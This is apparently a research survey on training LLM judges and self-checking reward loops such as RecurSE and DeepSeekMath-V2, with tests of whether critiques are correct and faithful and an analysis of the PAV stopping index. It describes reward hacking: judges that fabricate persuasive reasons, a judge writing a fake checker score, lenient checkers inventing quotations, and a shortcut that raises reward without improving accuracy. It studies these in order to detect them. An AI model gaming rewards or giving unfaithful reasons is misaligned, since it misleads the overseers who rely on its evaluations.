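The judge never changes, but its discrimination falls to zero in one round because the only mistakes left are the persuasive ones. Accuracy doubles and then starts to fall. Rad and colleagues allow for this. They note that the error rates may drift as the model and judge change together, and that their formula gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

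An average discrimination of 0.63 on the starting model's answers is therefore a poor predictor of how long the loop will help. Sorting the wrong answers by type is more informative, because it can reveal a type that the judge accepts about as often as correct answers. In this example, it would have revealed the persuasive mistakes before training began. By the time discrimination on current answers reaches zero, the run has already stopped helping, so a stopping rule should end it while discrimination is still clearly positive but falling.

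## Checking the model's critiques of its own work

A judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human reviewers preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first broke the limit and left out the product's name. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer, so both were correct by pairwise accuracy. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the reviewers' four points, but o3-mini's matched none. It praised the emojis, the layout and a heading that claimed the adverts were under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters.

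A judge's bad reasons may do harm when its verdicts are used as a training reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost the same accuracy on a set of human preferences (74.1% and 74.7%). Among correct verdicts, the judge's reasons missed the point of a reference explanation in 40.0% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B. They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The comparison covers only two judges, and they differ in more than their reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them, so the percentages partly measure agreement with Gemini.

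In a loop with a checker, the connection is more direct because the checker's score for the judge's reasoning becomes the reward. If the checker gives high scores to convincing fabrications, the judge learns to write more of them.

### Three properties that can come apart

Suppose a prompt asks for a concert announcement of at most 50 words that includes the ticket price. Answer A is 62 words of plain prose, and answer B is 44 words in bullet points. Both give the price. The gold label is B. The judge writes that A is over the word limit and leaves out the ticket price, so B is better. The checker gives this evaluation 4 out of 4.

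The verdict is right, and one of the two flaws the judge named is real. Suppose the experimenters shorten A to 48 words and the judge still picks B, but when they leave A unchanged and rewrite B's bullet points as prose, the judge switches to A. Then the bullet points decided the verdict, though the judge never mentioned them.

| Property | What to compare | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *Critique correctness* | The named flaws and merits with the answers | One of two flaws is real |
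| *Critique faithfulness* | The verdict before and after changing what the critique names | Fails, because the layout decided the verdict |
| *Checker fidelity* | The checker's score with a score computed from gold labels | Perfect, if the gold score counts only verdicts |

The last row depends on the formula for the gold score. Liu and colleagues set it to four times the share of rules that the judge marks correctly, so an evaluation with a correct verdict gets a 4, whatever its reasons. If a person who read the reasons would give it a 2, the checker's error would be half the scale.

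### Four tests

#### Verify each named flaw

Critique correctness is the share of claims in the model's critiques that are true. An evaluator can measure it by splitting each critique into single claims and checking every claim against the answers. A program can count words or run code, and a person can check the rest.

Vague claims need a separate count, because a judge could otherwise raise its share of true claims by writing only claims like "B flows better", which nobody can refute. A claim also fails if it rests on a false one, as when a judge concludes that a total is wrong because the answer "adds 17 and 25 to get 43", but the answer really says 42. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by giving each claim the validity of the weakest step it depends on.

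This test can't detect flaws that a critique overlooks. A critique that correctly reports one spelling mistake but misses a dangerous medical error gets full marks. To measure coverage, Sun and colleagues have a separate model list the important differences between two answers before it sees any critique, and then check how many of those differences the judge mentions.

#### Repair the flaw and ask again

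Faithfulness is a question about causes, so the way to test it is to change something and run the judge again.

1. Take a pair on which the judge has named a flaw in the losing answer.
2. Repair that flaw and change as little else as possible.
3. Have the judge compare the repaired answer with the same rival, in both orders.
4. Make an edit of similar size that leaves the flaw in place, and repeat the comparison.
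5. Over many pairs, compare how often the verdict changes after a repair with how often it changes after the other edit.

Step 4 matters because any edit can change a close verdict. A single pair is weak evidence, since the rival may still be better for a reason the judge hadn't needed to mention. A verdict can also have several reasons that would each be enough alone. As *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) explains, removing any one of them then changes nothing, so every reason looks irrelevant. Repairing all the named flaws together, as well as one at a time, avoids this mistake. If the verdict stays the same after the joint repair, something the critique left out was enough to decide it.

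Experiments of this kind often find a gap between the reason a model states and what its verdict depends on. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) asked seven models to decide legal questions and name the statute or precedent behind each decision. The models named the correct authority in at least 66.7% of cases. But when the experimenters replaced that authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same, the verdict changed in at most 21.7% of cases on one benchmark, and in 30% to 77% on two others. The facts alone may have been enough to support some of the unchanged verdicts, but naming the right authority was still a poor guide to whether the verdict depended on it.

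Another useful check is to change things the critique doesn't mention. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. Changing the person's race and marital status, which the explanation hadn't mentioned, reversed the prediction even though the occupation stayed the same. The paper's overall argument, however, is that such explanations do help to predict a model's behaviour. For judges, the obvious things to change are length, layout, position and authorship. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed labels attached to summaries and found that judges frequently wrote explanations to fit the label, though it tested only summarisation and gave no error margins.

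#### Plant a known flaw

One way to test the judge's critiques is to take answers that people have checked, insert one definite error into a copy of each, such as a wrong date or a missing step, and have the judge critique both versions. The judge has found the flaw only if it identifies that error and where it occurs. A remark that the answer "could be more accurate" doesn't count. The critiques of the clean versions show how often the judge reports the same flaw when it isn't there.

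This test measures missed flaws without new labelling, because the experimenter knows which flaws were planted. But planted errors tend to be cruder than the ones a trained model makes, so a judge that finds 90% of planted flaws may find far fewer natural ones. The result is therefore more useful for comparing checkpoints than for estimating the judge's performance.

Sometimes the judge will give the damaged version a worse verdict without naming the flaw, which suggests that it detected something it didn't state. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) introduced a way to measure this gap. A model writes several answers to a question, and the experimenters select the best one in two ways, first by the model's own rating of whether each answer is flawed and then by the severity of the flaws its critiques describe. If the ratings select better answers, the model can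 detect flaws that it fails to put into words. The paper found signs of this even in large models. On three artificial tasks, including addition and sorting words alphabetically, the critiques selected better answers than the ratings did, but they had help from a person who checked whether each critique was valid.

#### Hide the verdict

A developer can test whether a critique helps a reader predict the judge's choice by removing the verdict, along with phrases such as "B is better", and having the reader infer which answer the judge chose. The reader should guess first from the two answers alone, then again after reading the edited critique. Without the first guess, a reader who could already see that B is better would seem to have learned it from the critique. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this kind of two-phase design to test whether explanations help a reader predict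 a model's answers to follow-up questions.

A test of whether explanations help a reader predict a model's answers has to make the reader guess every time. In one condition of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 acted as the reader and predicted 44.5% of a model's answers correctly without an explanation and 58.6% with one. But with explanations it also attempted more of the questions, 76.4% instead of 60.7%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%. If we give half credit for each skipped question, which is what a random yes-or-no guess would earn on average, the overall gain shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6.

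Sun and colleagues have a stricter version, which measures whether the stated reasons are enough to settle the verdict. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The comparison on that criterion runs from −1 (B is much better) to +1 (A is much better). The critique narrows this range, and $L_k$ is the lowest value it leaves open. If the judge chose A, the support that its reasons guarantee is

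$$B = \sum_k \omega_k L_k$$

Suppose accuracy has weight 0.5, completeness 0.3 and style 0.2. A critique shows that A is more accurate by at least 0.5 and doesn't mention the other two. Then $B = 0.25 - 0.3 - 0.2 = -0.25$, so A could still be worse overall, given only the stated reasons. If the critique also shows a tie on completeness, $B$ rises to $0.05$, and A wins even if its style is as bad as possible.

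An invented reason can pass both versions of this test. The concert critique passes both, because anyone who reads that A is too long and lacks the price will infer that the judge chose B. Hiding the verdict can show that a reason doesn't support it, but we need the repair test to find out whether the reason caused it.

### What training does to a judge's reasons

Wang and colleagues split human reviewers' explanations into separate points and measured what share of those points a judge's five most important reasons matched. Each reason could match only one point, so a broad complaint couldn't count for several. The best of 19 models matched about 40% of the points. A reason that matched no point could still be valid, because the reviewers may not have listed every valid reason. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to all comparisons with reference explanations.

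How a critique score changes during training is more informative than its level. Wang and colleagues trained judges on human preferences. They rewarded some judges only for the correct verdict, and for others they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones.

| Training | Match with human reasons | Same, on creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
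|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

During training, the judge learned to pick the right answer about equally well with both rewards. But with the verdict-only reward, it increasingly replaced specific evidence with general praise for the winner. The large improvement in the last row is less surprising, because training rewarded the same kind of match that the first column measures. On creative writing, where other people had written the reasons, the gain over the untrained judge was only 1.4 points.

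Better reasons seemed to make a better reward. A model trained with the judge in the last row scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error margins. Lai and colleagues report that verdict-only training on the same human preferences raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% in a 14-billion-parameter judge but left it almost unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter one.

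Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that a judge's reasons can drift when only its verdicts are rewarded, because the reward gives the same credit to every word the judge writes and never separately rewards choosing the right criterion. They instead trained judges to imitate what the same model would write after seeing a human reviewer's explanation. These judges did 2 to 9 points better on subjective tasks than judges trained on verdicts alone, and about as well on objective tasks, where everyone agrees that correctness is the criterion. Reasons therefore probably deserve more attention in a self-training loop for essays or advice than in one for arithmetic.

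Rewarding only the judge's reasoning also fails. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. Hiding the verdict and having a reader infer it from the reasoning would catch this failure.

### A second verifier for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the correctness of critiques as part of a training reward. The system writes mathematical proofs, and a verifier lists the flaws in each proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is a mathematician's. A verifier that correctly scored a bad proof 0 therefore got the full reward even if the flaws it listed didn't exist.

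To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of the first verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. It checks whether each reported flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score the first verifier gave. The first verifier's reward then became the product of the two parts, so the verifier had to satisfy both. The table shows this calculation for a proof with a fatal error.

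| The verifier's analysis | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports no flaw and gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Invents a flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the real flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which are to accept an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The meta-verifier catches invented flaws, and the mathematician's score catches missed ones. If a loop used this design without the mathematicians' scores, the verifier could get the full reward by never reporting a flaw.

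With the meta-verifier in place, the average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the gain may not reflect better analyses, because the meta-verifier produced the ratings itself after training had optimised the analyses to score well with it. Still, anyone who tracked only the accuracy of the proof scores would have missed any change in the analyses.

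In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human labels. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses had given it, or full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. The procedure depends on the verifier finding each flaw at least some of the time. If the verifier has a 30% chance of finding a flaw per attempt, eight independent attempts will find it 94% of the time. If it never recognises that kind of flaw, more attempts don't help, and the procedure gives a bad proof full marks.

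### A loop that scores its own reasoning

Liu and colleagues use no expert scores in RecurSE's reward. Each training step has two passes.

1. The judge reads a conversation, an answer and a numbered list of rules. It reasons about each rule and ends with a YES or NO for each. It does this eight times for the same answer.
2. A copy of the judge, acting as the checker, reads everything the judge read, along with one of the eight evaluations. It considers whether the judge applied each rule correctly and gives the evaluation a single score from 0 to 4.
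3. The training algorithm compares the eight scores and makes the better-scored evaluations more likely.
4. The system copies the judge's new weights into the checker.

The checker is instructed to give a 4 only to an evaluation in which every rule judgement is correct and the analysis is clear, and a 0 only to one in which every judgement is wrong and the explanation is very poor. Although the checker is supposed to examine the reasoning, most of the scale concerns whether the judgements are correct, and the instructions don't address faithfulness.

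A program also inspects each evaluation before the checker's score counts. It rejects the evaluation if any rule lacks a readable verdict, or if the text contains the markers the checker uses for its own score. Without the second check, the judge could write a fake score of 4 at the end of its evaluation, and the system might read it as the checker's.

#### The shortcut when both passes answer YES or NO

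In a simpler version of the loop, the checker also answered YES or NO for each rule, and the reward was the share of its answers that were YES. The judge and the checker have the same weights, so an update that makes the judge more likely to write YES can do the same to the checker, which raises the reward without improving the judge's judgements.

Liu and colleagues compared the two designs between steps 10 and 100 of training, using held-out examples.

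| | Checker answers YES or NO | Checker gives one score from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's share of YES verdicts | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.707 → 0.695 |
| Reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

With YES-or-NO checking, the reward rose by 0.233 but accuracy did not change. With the separate score, the reward rose less and accuracy improved by 6.3 points. The accuracies in this experiment are higher than the rule accuracies Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the same held-out set, so they are best compared only with each other.

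The experiment is good evidence for the separate score but weaker evidence for the explanation. The two designs differ in the words the checker writes, in whether it scores rules one by one or the evaluation as a whole, and in whether clarity counts. A version in which the checker marks each rule "correct" or "incorrect" would separate these possible causes. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the new format prevents every shortcut, and the reward still rose almost three times as much as accuracy.

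Developers of other loops can check for this shortcut with little effort by giving the checker a fixed set of evaluations, half of them known to be wrong, and tracking the share it approves in each half as training proceeds. The checker is becoming more lenient if both shares rise, and more accurate if only the share for correct evaluations rises.

### How checkers fail late in training

The separate score delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. In the main run, the checker's average error on the 0-to-4 scale fell from 1.64 to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32 by step 200. Liu and colleagues read the checker's outputs from steps 160 to 200 and describe three kinds of failure. They give no counts, so we don't know which was most common.

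The first is leniency. The late checker gave mediocre evaluations a 3 or a 4 and barely distinguished between them. Liu and colleagues say that this leaves the judge without a training signal, which is true when all eight scores are equal. When only one score differs, group-relative training magnifies the difference, and more so in larger groups. A single 4 gets an advantage of +1.73 in a group with three 3s and +2.65 in a group with seven.

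When the judge's evaluation was flawed, the late checker also sometimes quoted words that didn't exist or misread a rule to justify a high score. Software can catch invented quotations without gold labels by searching for each quotation in the text it supposedly comes from. A misread rule is harder to catch because the quotation may be accurate even though the interpretation is wrong.

Finally, some of the checker's reasoning grew so long that it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (word fragments) before the checker gave a score. The share of readable scores rose from 87% to 96% by step 130 and dipped slightly after step 160. If training had stopped only when this share fell by more than 5% from its peak, it would have continued to step 160, by which time performance on other benchmarks had begun to fall.

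Unreadable scores also distort the measurement of checker fidelity, because Liu and colleagues count each one as an error of 4 points. At the start, when about 13% of scores were unreadable, these would have contributed roughly 0.52 of the average error of 1.64. At step 130 they would have contributed about 0.16 of 1.03. Among readable scores alone, the error fell from about 1.3 to 0.9. Making a score readable reduces its error by only about 3 points, because readable scores have errors too. The rise in readable scores therefore explains about 0.26 of the total improvement of 0.61, and better scoring explains the rest. It is better to report the share of unreadable scores separately from the error among readable ones, since a longer token limit might reduce only the former.

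### What a checker with the judge's weights cannot see

A checker with the same weights as the judge probably shares its false beliefs. Suppose the judge applies a rule about drug dosage wrongly in five of its eight evaluations and correctly in three. If the checker shares the mistake, it might give the five wrong evaluations a 4 and the three correct ones a 2. The wrong evaluations then get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29, so the update makes the mistake more common. Once all eight evaluations contain the mistake, they all get the same score, and the loop can't detect or correct it.

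Running the checker several times and averaging its scores reduces random errors, but not errors that the runs share. Shao and colleagues found a related problem: when their proof writer had to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Making a model commit to its own answer before it sees another, as Zhou did, removes the bias toward agreeing, but doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

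Using a different model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues tried a separate 27-billion-parameter model from the same family as their 9-billion-parameter judge. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the resulting judge scored 79.8%, compared with 82.5% for the untrained judge and 85.9% for the judge trained with the synchronised checker. But it scored slightly higher than the synchronised judge on two other benchmarks, and its performance was more stable. Between its best checkpoint and its last, it lost only 0.1 points on HealthBench, while the synchronised judge lost 3.0. A frozen copy of the untrained judge was a poor checker in the long run, with a loss of 9 points on the same benchmark. On this evidence, updating the checker helps the loop learn and a separate checker may help keep it stable, but this was one experiment with one model family.

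A checker cannot tell whether a critique is faithful just by reading it, no matter who trained the checker. In the concert example, even a close reading of the critique would not reveal that bullet points decided the verdict. Finding that out requires editing the answers and running the judge again. This takes compute but no gold labels, so it is practical at every measurement, even when human labels are scarce.

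Human effort is better spent checking whether the reasons in critiques are correct, since the gold labels in RecurSE cover only the verdicts. Under those labels, if a critique has the right verdict by luck and invented reasons, a checker that gives it a 2 counts as inaccurate and one that gives it a 4 counts as perfect. To correct this, people can take a random sample of held-out critiques at each measurement and check whether the flaws they name are real. They should also read some of the critiques that the checker scored highest, since training will make critiques like these more common.

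## Combining accuracy and critique checks in one index

After step 130 of RecurSE's main run, the judge's accuracy on the held-out rules kept rising, while the checker's scores, on a scale of 0 to 4, became less accurate. Choosing one checkpoint therefore means deciding how much checker error to accept for each extra point of judge accuracy. Liu and colleagues make this trade-off using Pairwise Advantage Validity (PAV), a weighted average of the two measurements.

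### Where the weights come from

SV-HARD is the human-verified set of prompts. For the judge's evaluation $i$ of one of these prompts, let $S_i$ be the checker's score and $U_i$ the gold score, which is four times the share of rules the judge got right. The checker's error is $\delta_i = S_i - U_i$. Let $e$ be the average of $|\delta_i|$ divided by 4, which is between 0 and 1. The checker's fidelity is $1-e$.

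Group-relative training compares the scores of several evaluations of the same answer, so what matters is the error in the difference between two scores:

$$(S_i - S_j) - (U_i - U_j) = \delta_i - \delta_j$$

The triangle inequality limits its size:

$$\frac{|\delta_i - \delta_j|}{4} \le \frac{|\delta_i| + |\delta_j|}{4}$$

The right-hand side is $2e$ on average, which covers the case where the checker's two errors add up. Suppose one evaluation deserves a 2 and another a 4. If the checker gives both a 3, it is off by one point in opposite directions, and the difference between the scores is 0 instead of 2. If it gives them a 1 and a 3, the errors are just as large but cancel, so the difference is correct.

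Liu and colleagues then add the judge's own error rate, $1-A$, where $A$ is its accuracy. The total, $(1-A) + 2e$, runs from 0 for a perfect judge and checker to 3. Turning it around so that higher is better, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, gives

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

The checker's fidelity therefore counts twice as much as the judge's accuracy. $A$ is the share of single YES-or-NO rules that the judge marks correctly, and "pairwise" in the index's name refers to differences between two checker scores. The formula does not measure how often the judge picks the better of two answers. In a loop whose judge compares answers, pairwise judgement accuracy could replace $A$. Liu and colleagues sketch a version based on human preferences but leave testing it to future work.

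### PAV in the main run

At step 130, $e$ is 1.03/4 = 0.2575, so $V$ is (0.737 + 2 × 0.7425)/3 = 0.741. Liu and colleagues report 0.742, and rounding explains the difference. The table gives the same calculation for the start and end of the run, next to the results on the four transfer tests, which were not used to choose the checkpoint.

| Step | Rule accuracy | Checker error | PAV | HealthBench | RubricBench | CheckEval | ProfBench |
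|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8% | 1.64 | 0.60 | 82.5% | 76.0% | 0.422 | 73.1% |
| 130 | 73.7% | 1.03 | 0.74 | 85.9% | 79.1% | 0.441 | 74.7% |
| 200 | 75.9% | 1.32 | 0.70 | 82.9% | 77.8% | 0.345 | 71.5% |

HealthBench measures the judge's agreement with the majority of a group of physicians on medical answers. RubricBench measures how often the judge's verdicts on the rules favour the better of two answers. CheckEval measures how well the judge's checklist results correlate with human ratings of summaries. ProfBench uses about 29 expert criteria per task.

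All four results improved between the start and step 130, and all four had fallen by step 200, so PAV peaked at a good point to stop. At step 200, PAV had kept about 70% of its earlier gain, which on its own would suggest that the final judge was much better than the untrained one. But CheckEval and ProfBench were below their starting values, and HealthBench was only 0.4 points above. PAV may help to find the best point within a run, but a value of 0.70 doesn't establish that a judge is good.

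It also helps to know how much each component contributed to a rise in a combined score. *Wnuan* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about a company's internal knowledge, reports that a combined validation reward rose by 0.238. Accuracy contributed 0.118 of this and the semantic quality of the answers 0.042. Compliance with the required format contributed 0.079, a third of the total.

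PAV's rise of 0.145 up to step 130 can be divided in much the same way. The judge's accuracy contributed about 0.04 and the checker the other 0.10. About 0.04 of the checker's part, nearly a third of the total rise, came from the checker finishing its output in the right format more often, which made more of its scores readable. The remaining 0.06 came from better scoring.

### PAV against simpler rules

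Liu and colleagues compared PAV with three other ways of choosing a checkpoint. For each transfer test, they subtracted the chosen checkpoint's score from the best score any checkpoint reached. The *mean regret* is the average of these differences over the four tests. Since scores on different tests can peak at different steps, even the best choice may have some regret.

| Model | Rule for choosing | Step | Tests better than before training | Mean regret |
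|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Highest PAV | 130 | 4 of 4 | 1.20 |
| | Highest rule accuracy | 180 | 2 of 4 | 5.41 |
| | Highest checker correlation | 200 | 2 of 4 | 5.51 |
| | End of the budget | 200 | 2 of 4 | 5.51 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Highest PAV | 160 | 4 of 4 | 0.49 |
| | Highest rule accuracy | 160 | 4 of 4 | 0.49 |
| | Highest checker correlation | 110 | 3 of 4 | 1.23 |
| | End of the budget | 200 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |

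For the Qwen model, PAV clearly did best, but the size of its lead depends on an odd choice of units. Between steps 130 and 200, HealthBench fell by 3.0 points, RubricBench by 1.3 and ProfBench by 3.2, while the CheckEval correlation fell by 0.096. The reported regrets only make sense if Liu and colleagues counted that last drop as 9.6 points, although elsewhere they warn against equating changes in this correlation with percentage points. On the three tests that do use percentages, stopping at step 130 instead of step 200 gave scores 2.5 points higher on average, which is a useful gain but smaller than the 4.3 points in the table.

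Liu and colleagues present the Gemma run as a replication because Gemma is a different family of models. The run shows the same rise and decline, but it doesn't show that PAV adds anything, because rule accuracy alone picked the same step. Gemma's gain on HealthBench also depends on the measure. The share of its verdicts matching the physicians' majority rose from 82.8% to 86.5%, but its official benchmark score, which compares the judge with each physician and weights YES and NO labels equally, fell slightly from 61.0 to 60.5. The official score may be the better guide, because a judge can match the majority more often by leaning towards the more common verdict. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved on the official score, from 65.4 to 66.3.

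Stopping early made little difference to the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, which trained for only 75 steps.

| Checkpoint | SV-HARD | HealthBench | RubricBench | CheckEval | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 0.521 | 74.9% |
| Chosen | 77.0% | 86.6% | 80.6% | 0.548 | 76.4% |
| Final | 75.6% | 86.5% | 81.9% | 0.548 | 75.1% |

The final checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher than the chosen one on RubricBench and 1.3 points lower on ProfBench, and the two scored almost the same on the other two tests. Rule accuracy on SV-HARD was also higher at the chosen checkpoint than at the end, so accuracy alone would have favoured it over the final one, without the checker's error. The evidence that PAV is better than accuracy alone comes from a single run of a single model.

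### What the control runs add

Liu and colleagues repeated the Qwen3.5-9B experiment with other training signals. In each cell with an arrow, the first number is from the checkpoint they treat as the run's peak, and the second is from the end of the run.

| Training signal | SV-HARD | CheckEval | HealthBench | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 60.8 | 0.422 | 82.5 | 76.0 |
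| Checker updated with the judge | 73.7 → 75.9 | 0.441 → 0.345 | 85.9 → 82.9 | 79.1 → 77.8 |
| Frozen copy of the untrained judge | 62.7 → 61.3 | 0.442 → 0.454 | 85.0 → 76.0 | 76.5 → 77.8 |
| Separate 27-billion-parameter checker | 73.1 → 72.4 | 0.471 → 0.459 | 79.8 → 79.7 | 79.9 → 79.4 |
| Agreement among the judge's own verdicts | 65.3 → 56.5 | 0.447 → 0.435 | 82.5 → 83.5 | 73.1 → 73.0 |
| Imitation of 17,000 evaluations by stronger models | 70.2 | 0.394 | 83.5 | 77.1 |

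With the frozen checker, the judge learned little about the hard rules. Later in that run, SV-HARD fell by only 1.4 points while HealthBench fell by 9, so relying on held-out accuracy is risky.

The agreement reward, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency, is given when the judge's verdict matches the majority and involves no checker. Accuracy on SV-HARD rose by 4.5 points and then fell below that of the untrained judge, as one would expect from sharpening. This doesn't rule out using consistency in combination with other components. *SERL* (2025) uses it to train a judge, but also trains the answerer in the same loop and has the judge compare answers in pairs. These differences are large enough that the two results need not conflict.

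Liu and colleagues conclude from the separate checker's results that a larger model can't replace a checker that changes along with the judge. The table supports this only for HealthBench. On RubricBench and CheckEval, the separate checker produced the better judge both at the peak and at the end, and its results were steadier, so a stopping rule would have helped little. The updated checker gave the best HealthBench result of any run, but its judge ended with the lowest CheckEval result of the four reinforcement learning runs. Stopping at the right point matters most with the updated checker, which is the design Liu and colleagues recommend.

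*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) gives some outside support for letting a model score itself. It studies agents that hand parts of a task to further calls and score the results with rubrics they write themselves. Before the rubrics were trained, self-scoring worked about as well as an external judge, and the 0.84-point gap was within the noise. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model's own scores made better rewards than a frontier model's scores. However, that training compared the rubrics with verified successes and failures, so it had an external check that RecurSE's reward lacks.

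The RecurSE comparisons also need repeating. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined the evidence in 114 studies of self-improving systems. For RecurSE, it records final tests on tasks that played no part in selection, but no repeated runs with independent tests, no statement that the runs with the updated and frozen checkers had equal budgets, and no null control. A null control is a run that keeps everything except the information in the feedback. For RecurSE, this could mean shuffling the checker's scores among the eight evaluations of each answer and measuring how far PAV still rises.

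An AI assistant produced most of the audit's codes, and no person reviewed each one, though an independent coder assessed the frozen-checker comparison. Single runs are normal in this field. Only 22% of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving tested the results of two or more runs. No independent replication of RecurSE or PAV seems to have appeared by October 2026.

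### What the bound leaves out

Liu and colleagues call $1-e$ "ranking fidelity", but it measures how close the checker's scores are to the correct ones, and a checker can rank evaluations perfectly while getting every score wrong. Suppose the correct scores for four evaluations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the checker gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its average error is one point, so its fidelity is only 0.75. PAV penalises this offset even though the differences between scores are all correct and group-relative training would make the same update as with perfect scores.

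The bound is also too loose to guarantee that two scores are in the correct order. At step 130, $2e$ is 0.515, which allows an average error of about 2.1 points in the difference between two scores. Most prompts in SV-HARD have two or three rules, so one wrong verdict should lower an evaluation's score by 2 or 1.3 points respectively. An error of 2.1 points could cancel or reverse either difference. The actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but we can't tell from $e$.

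#### A checker that always answers 4

Suppose a program that gives every evaluation a 4 replaced the checker. If an evaluation gets a share $u$ of its rules right, the program's error is $4 - 4u$, and dividing by 4 gives $1-u$. The program's fidelity is therefore the average of $u$, which is the judge's accuracy averaged prompt by prompt. Its scores are exactly right whenever the judge gets every rule right. Liu and colleagues report the judge's average accuracy and how often it gets every rule right, so we can compare the program with their checker.

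| | Step 0 | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SV-HARD, fidelity** | | | |
| Actual checker | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Always 4 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| **SV-HARD, exactly right scores** | | | |
| Actual checker | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Always 4 | 33.1% | 53.6% | 61.0% |
| **HealthBench, fidelity** | | | |
| Actual checker | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Always 4 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The program has the higher value in every comparison. If the formula used the program's fidelity, PAV would be 0.63 at the start, 0.76 at step 130 and 0.79 at step 200, so step 200 would rank highest of the three. But if a program gives every evaluation the same score, the advantages are all zero, and a judge trained on those scores would learn nothing.

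This calculation uses published averages and assumes that the judge's and checker's figures come from comparable samples of evaluations. Unreadable scores also lower the actual checker's fidelity, while the program has none. Without them, the checker's fidelity at step 130 would be about 0.77, about the same as the program's 0.776. Unreadable scores don't explain the gap at step 200, because even if a tenth of the checker's scores were unreadable, the fidelity of the rest would be only about 0.74.

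The judge's accuracy rose by 13 points during training on the actual checker's scores, so those scores must have contained information about which evaluations were better. But that information adds so little to fidelity that a constant scores higher.

The comparison also shows that the two parts of PAV overlap. The score an evaluation deserves depends on how many rules the judge got right, so when the judge improves, a lenient checker becomes more accurate without changing. For the program that always answers 4, PAV depends only on judge accuracy. This weakens one argument for PAV. Judge accuracy and checker fidelity on HealthBench peaked together near step 130, which Liu and colleagues treat as independent confirmation. But the constant program's fidelity on HealthBench also rises and then falls, because the judge's accuracy does.

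A low PAV is also hard to interpret. On prompts with two or three rules, a judge that tosses a coin for every rule, paired with a checker that always answers 2, would get a PAV of about 0.67, because the checker would be off by one point on average. The untrained Qwen model scored lower, at 0.60.

#### How much depends on the weight

Liu and colleagues fixed the weight of 2 in advance instead of tuning it to the results, which is a strength. But the derivation explains only the factor of 2 in the bound, not why an error in the judge's verdicts should count exactly as much as an equal error in a score difference. The factor also depends on the units. An error in the difference between two scores can be as large as 8 points, so dividing by 8 instead of 4 would put it on the same scale of 0 to 1 as the judge's error and give the two parts of the index equal weight.

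They report that the best stopping region stays centred on the same steps when fidelity has 1.59 to 11.03 times the weight of accuracy. That range is wide but excludes equal weighting. If the weight on fidelity is low enough, the choice for the Qwen model must move to step 180, where accuracy is highest.

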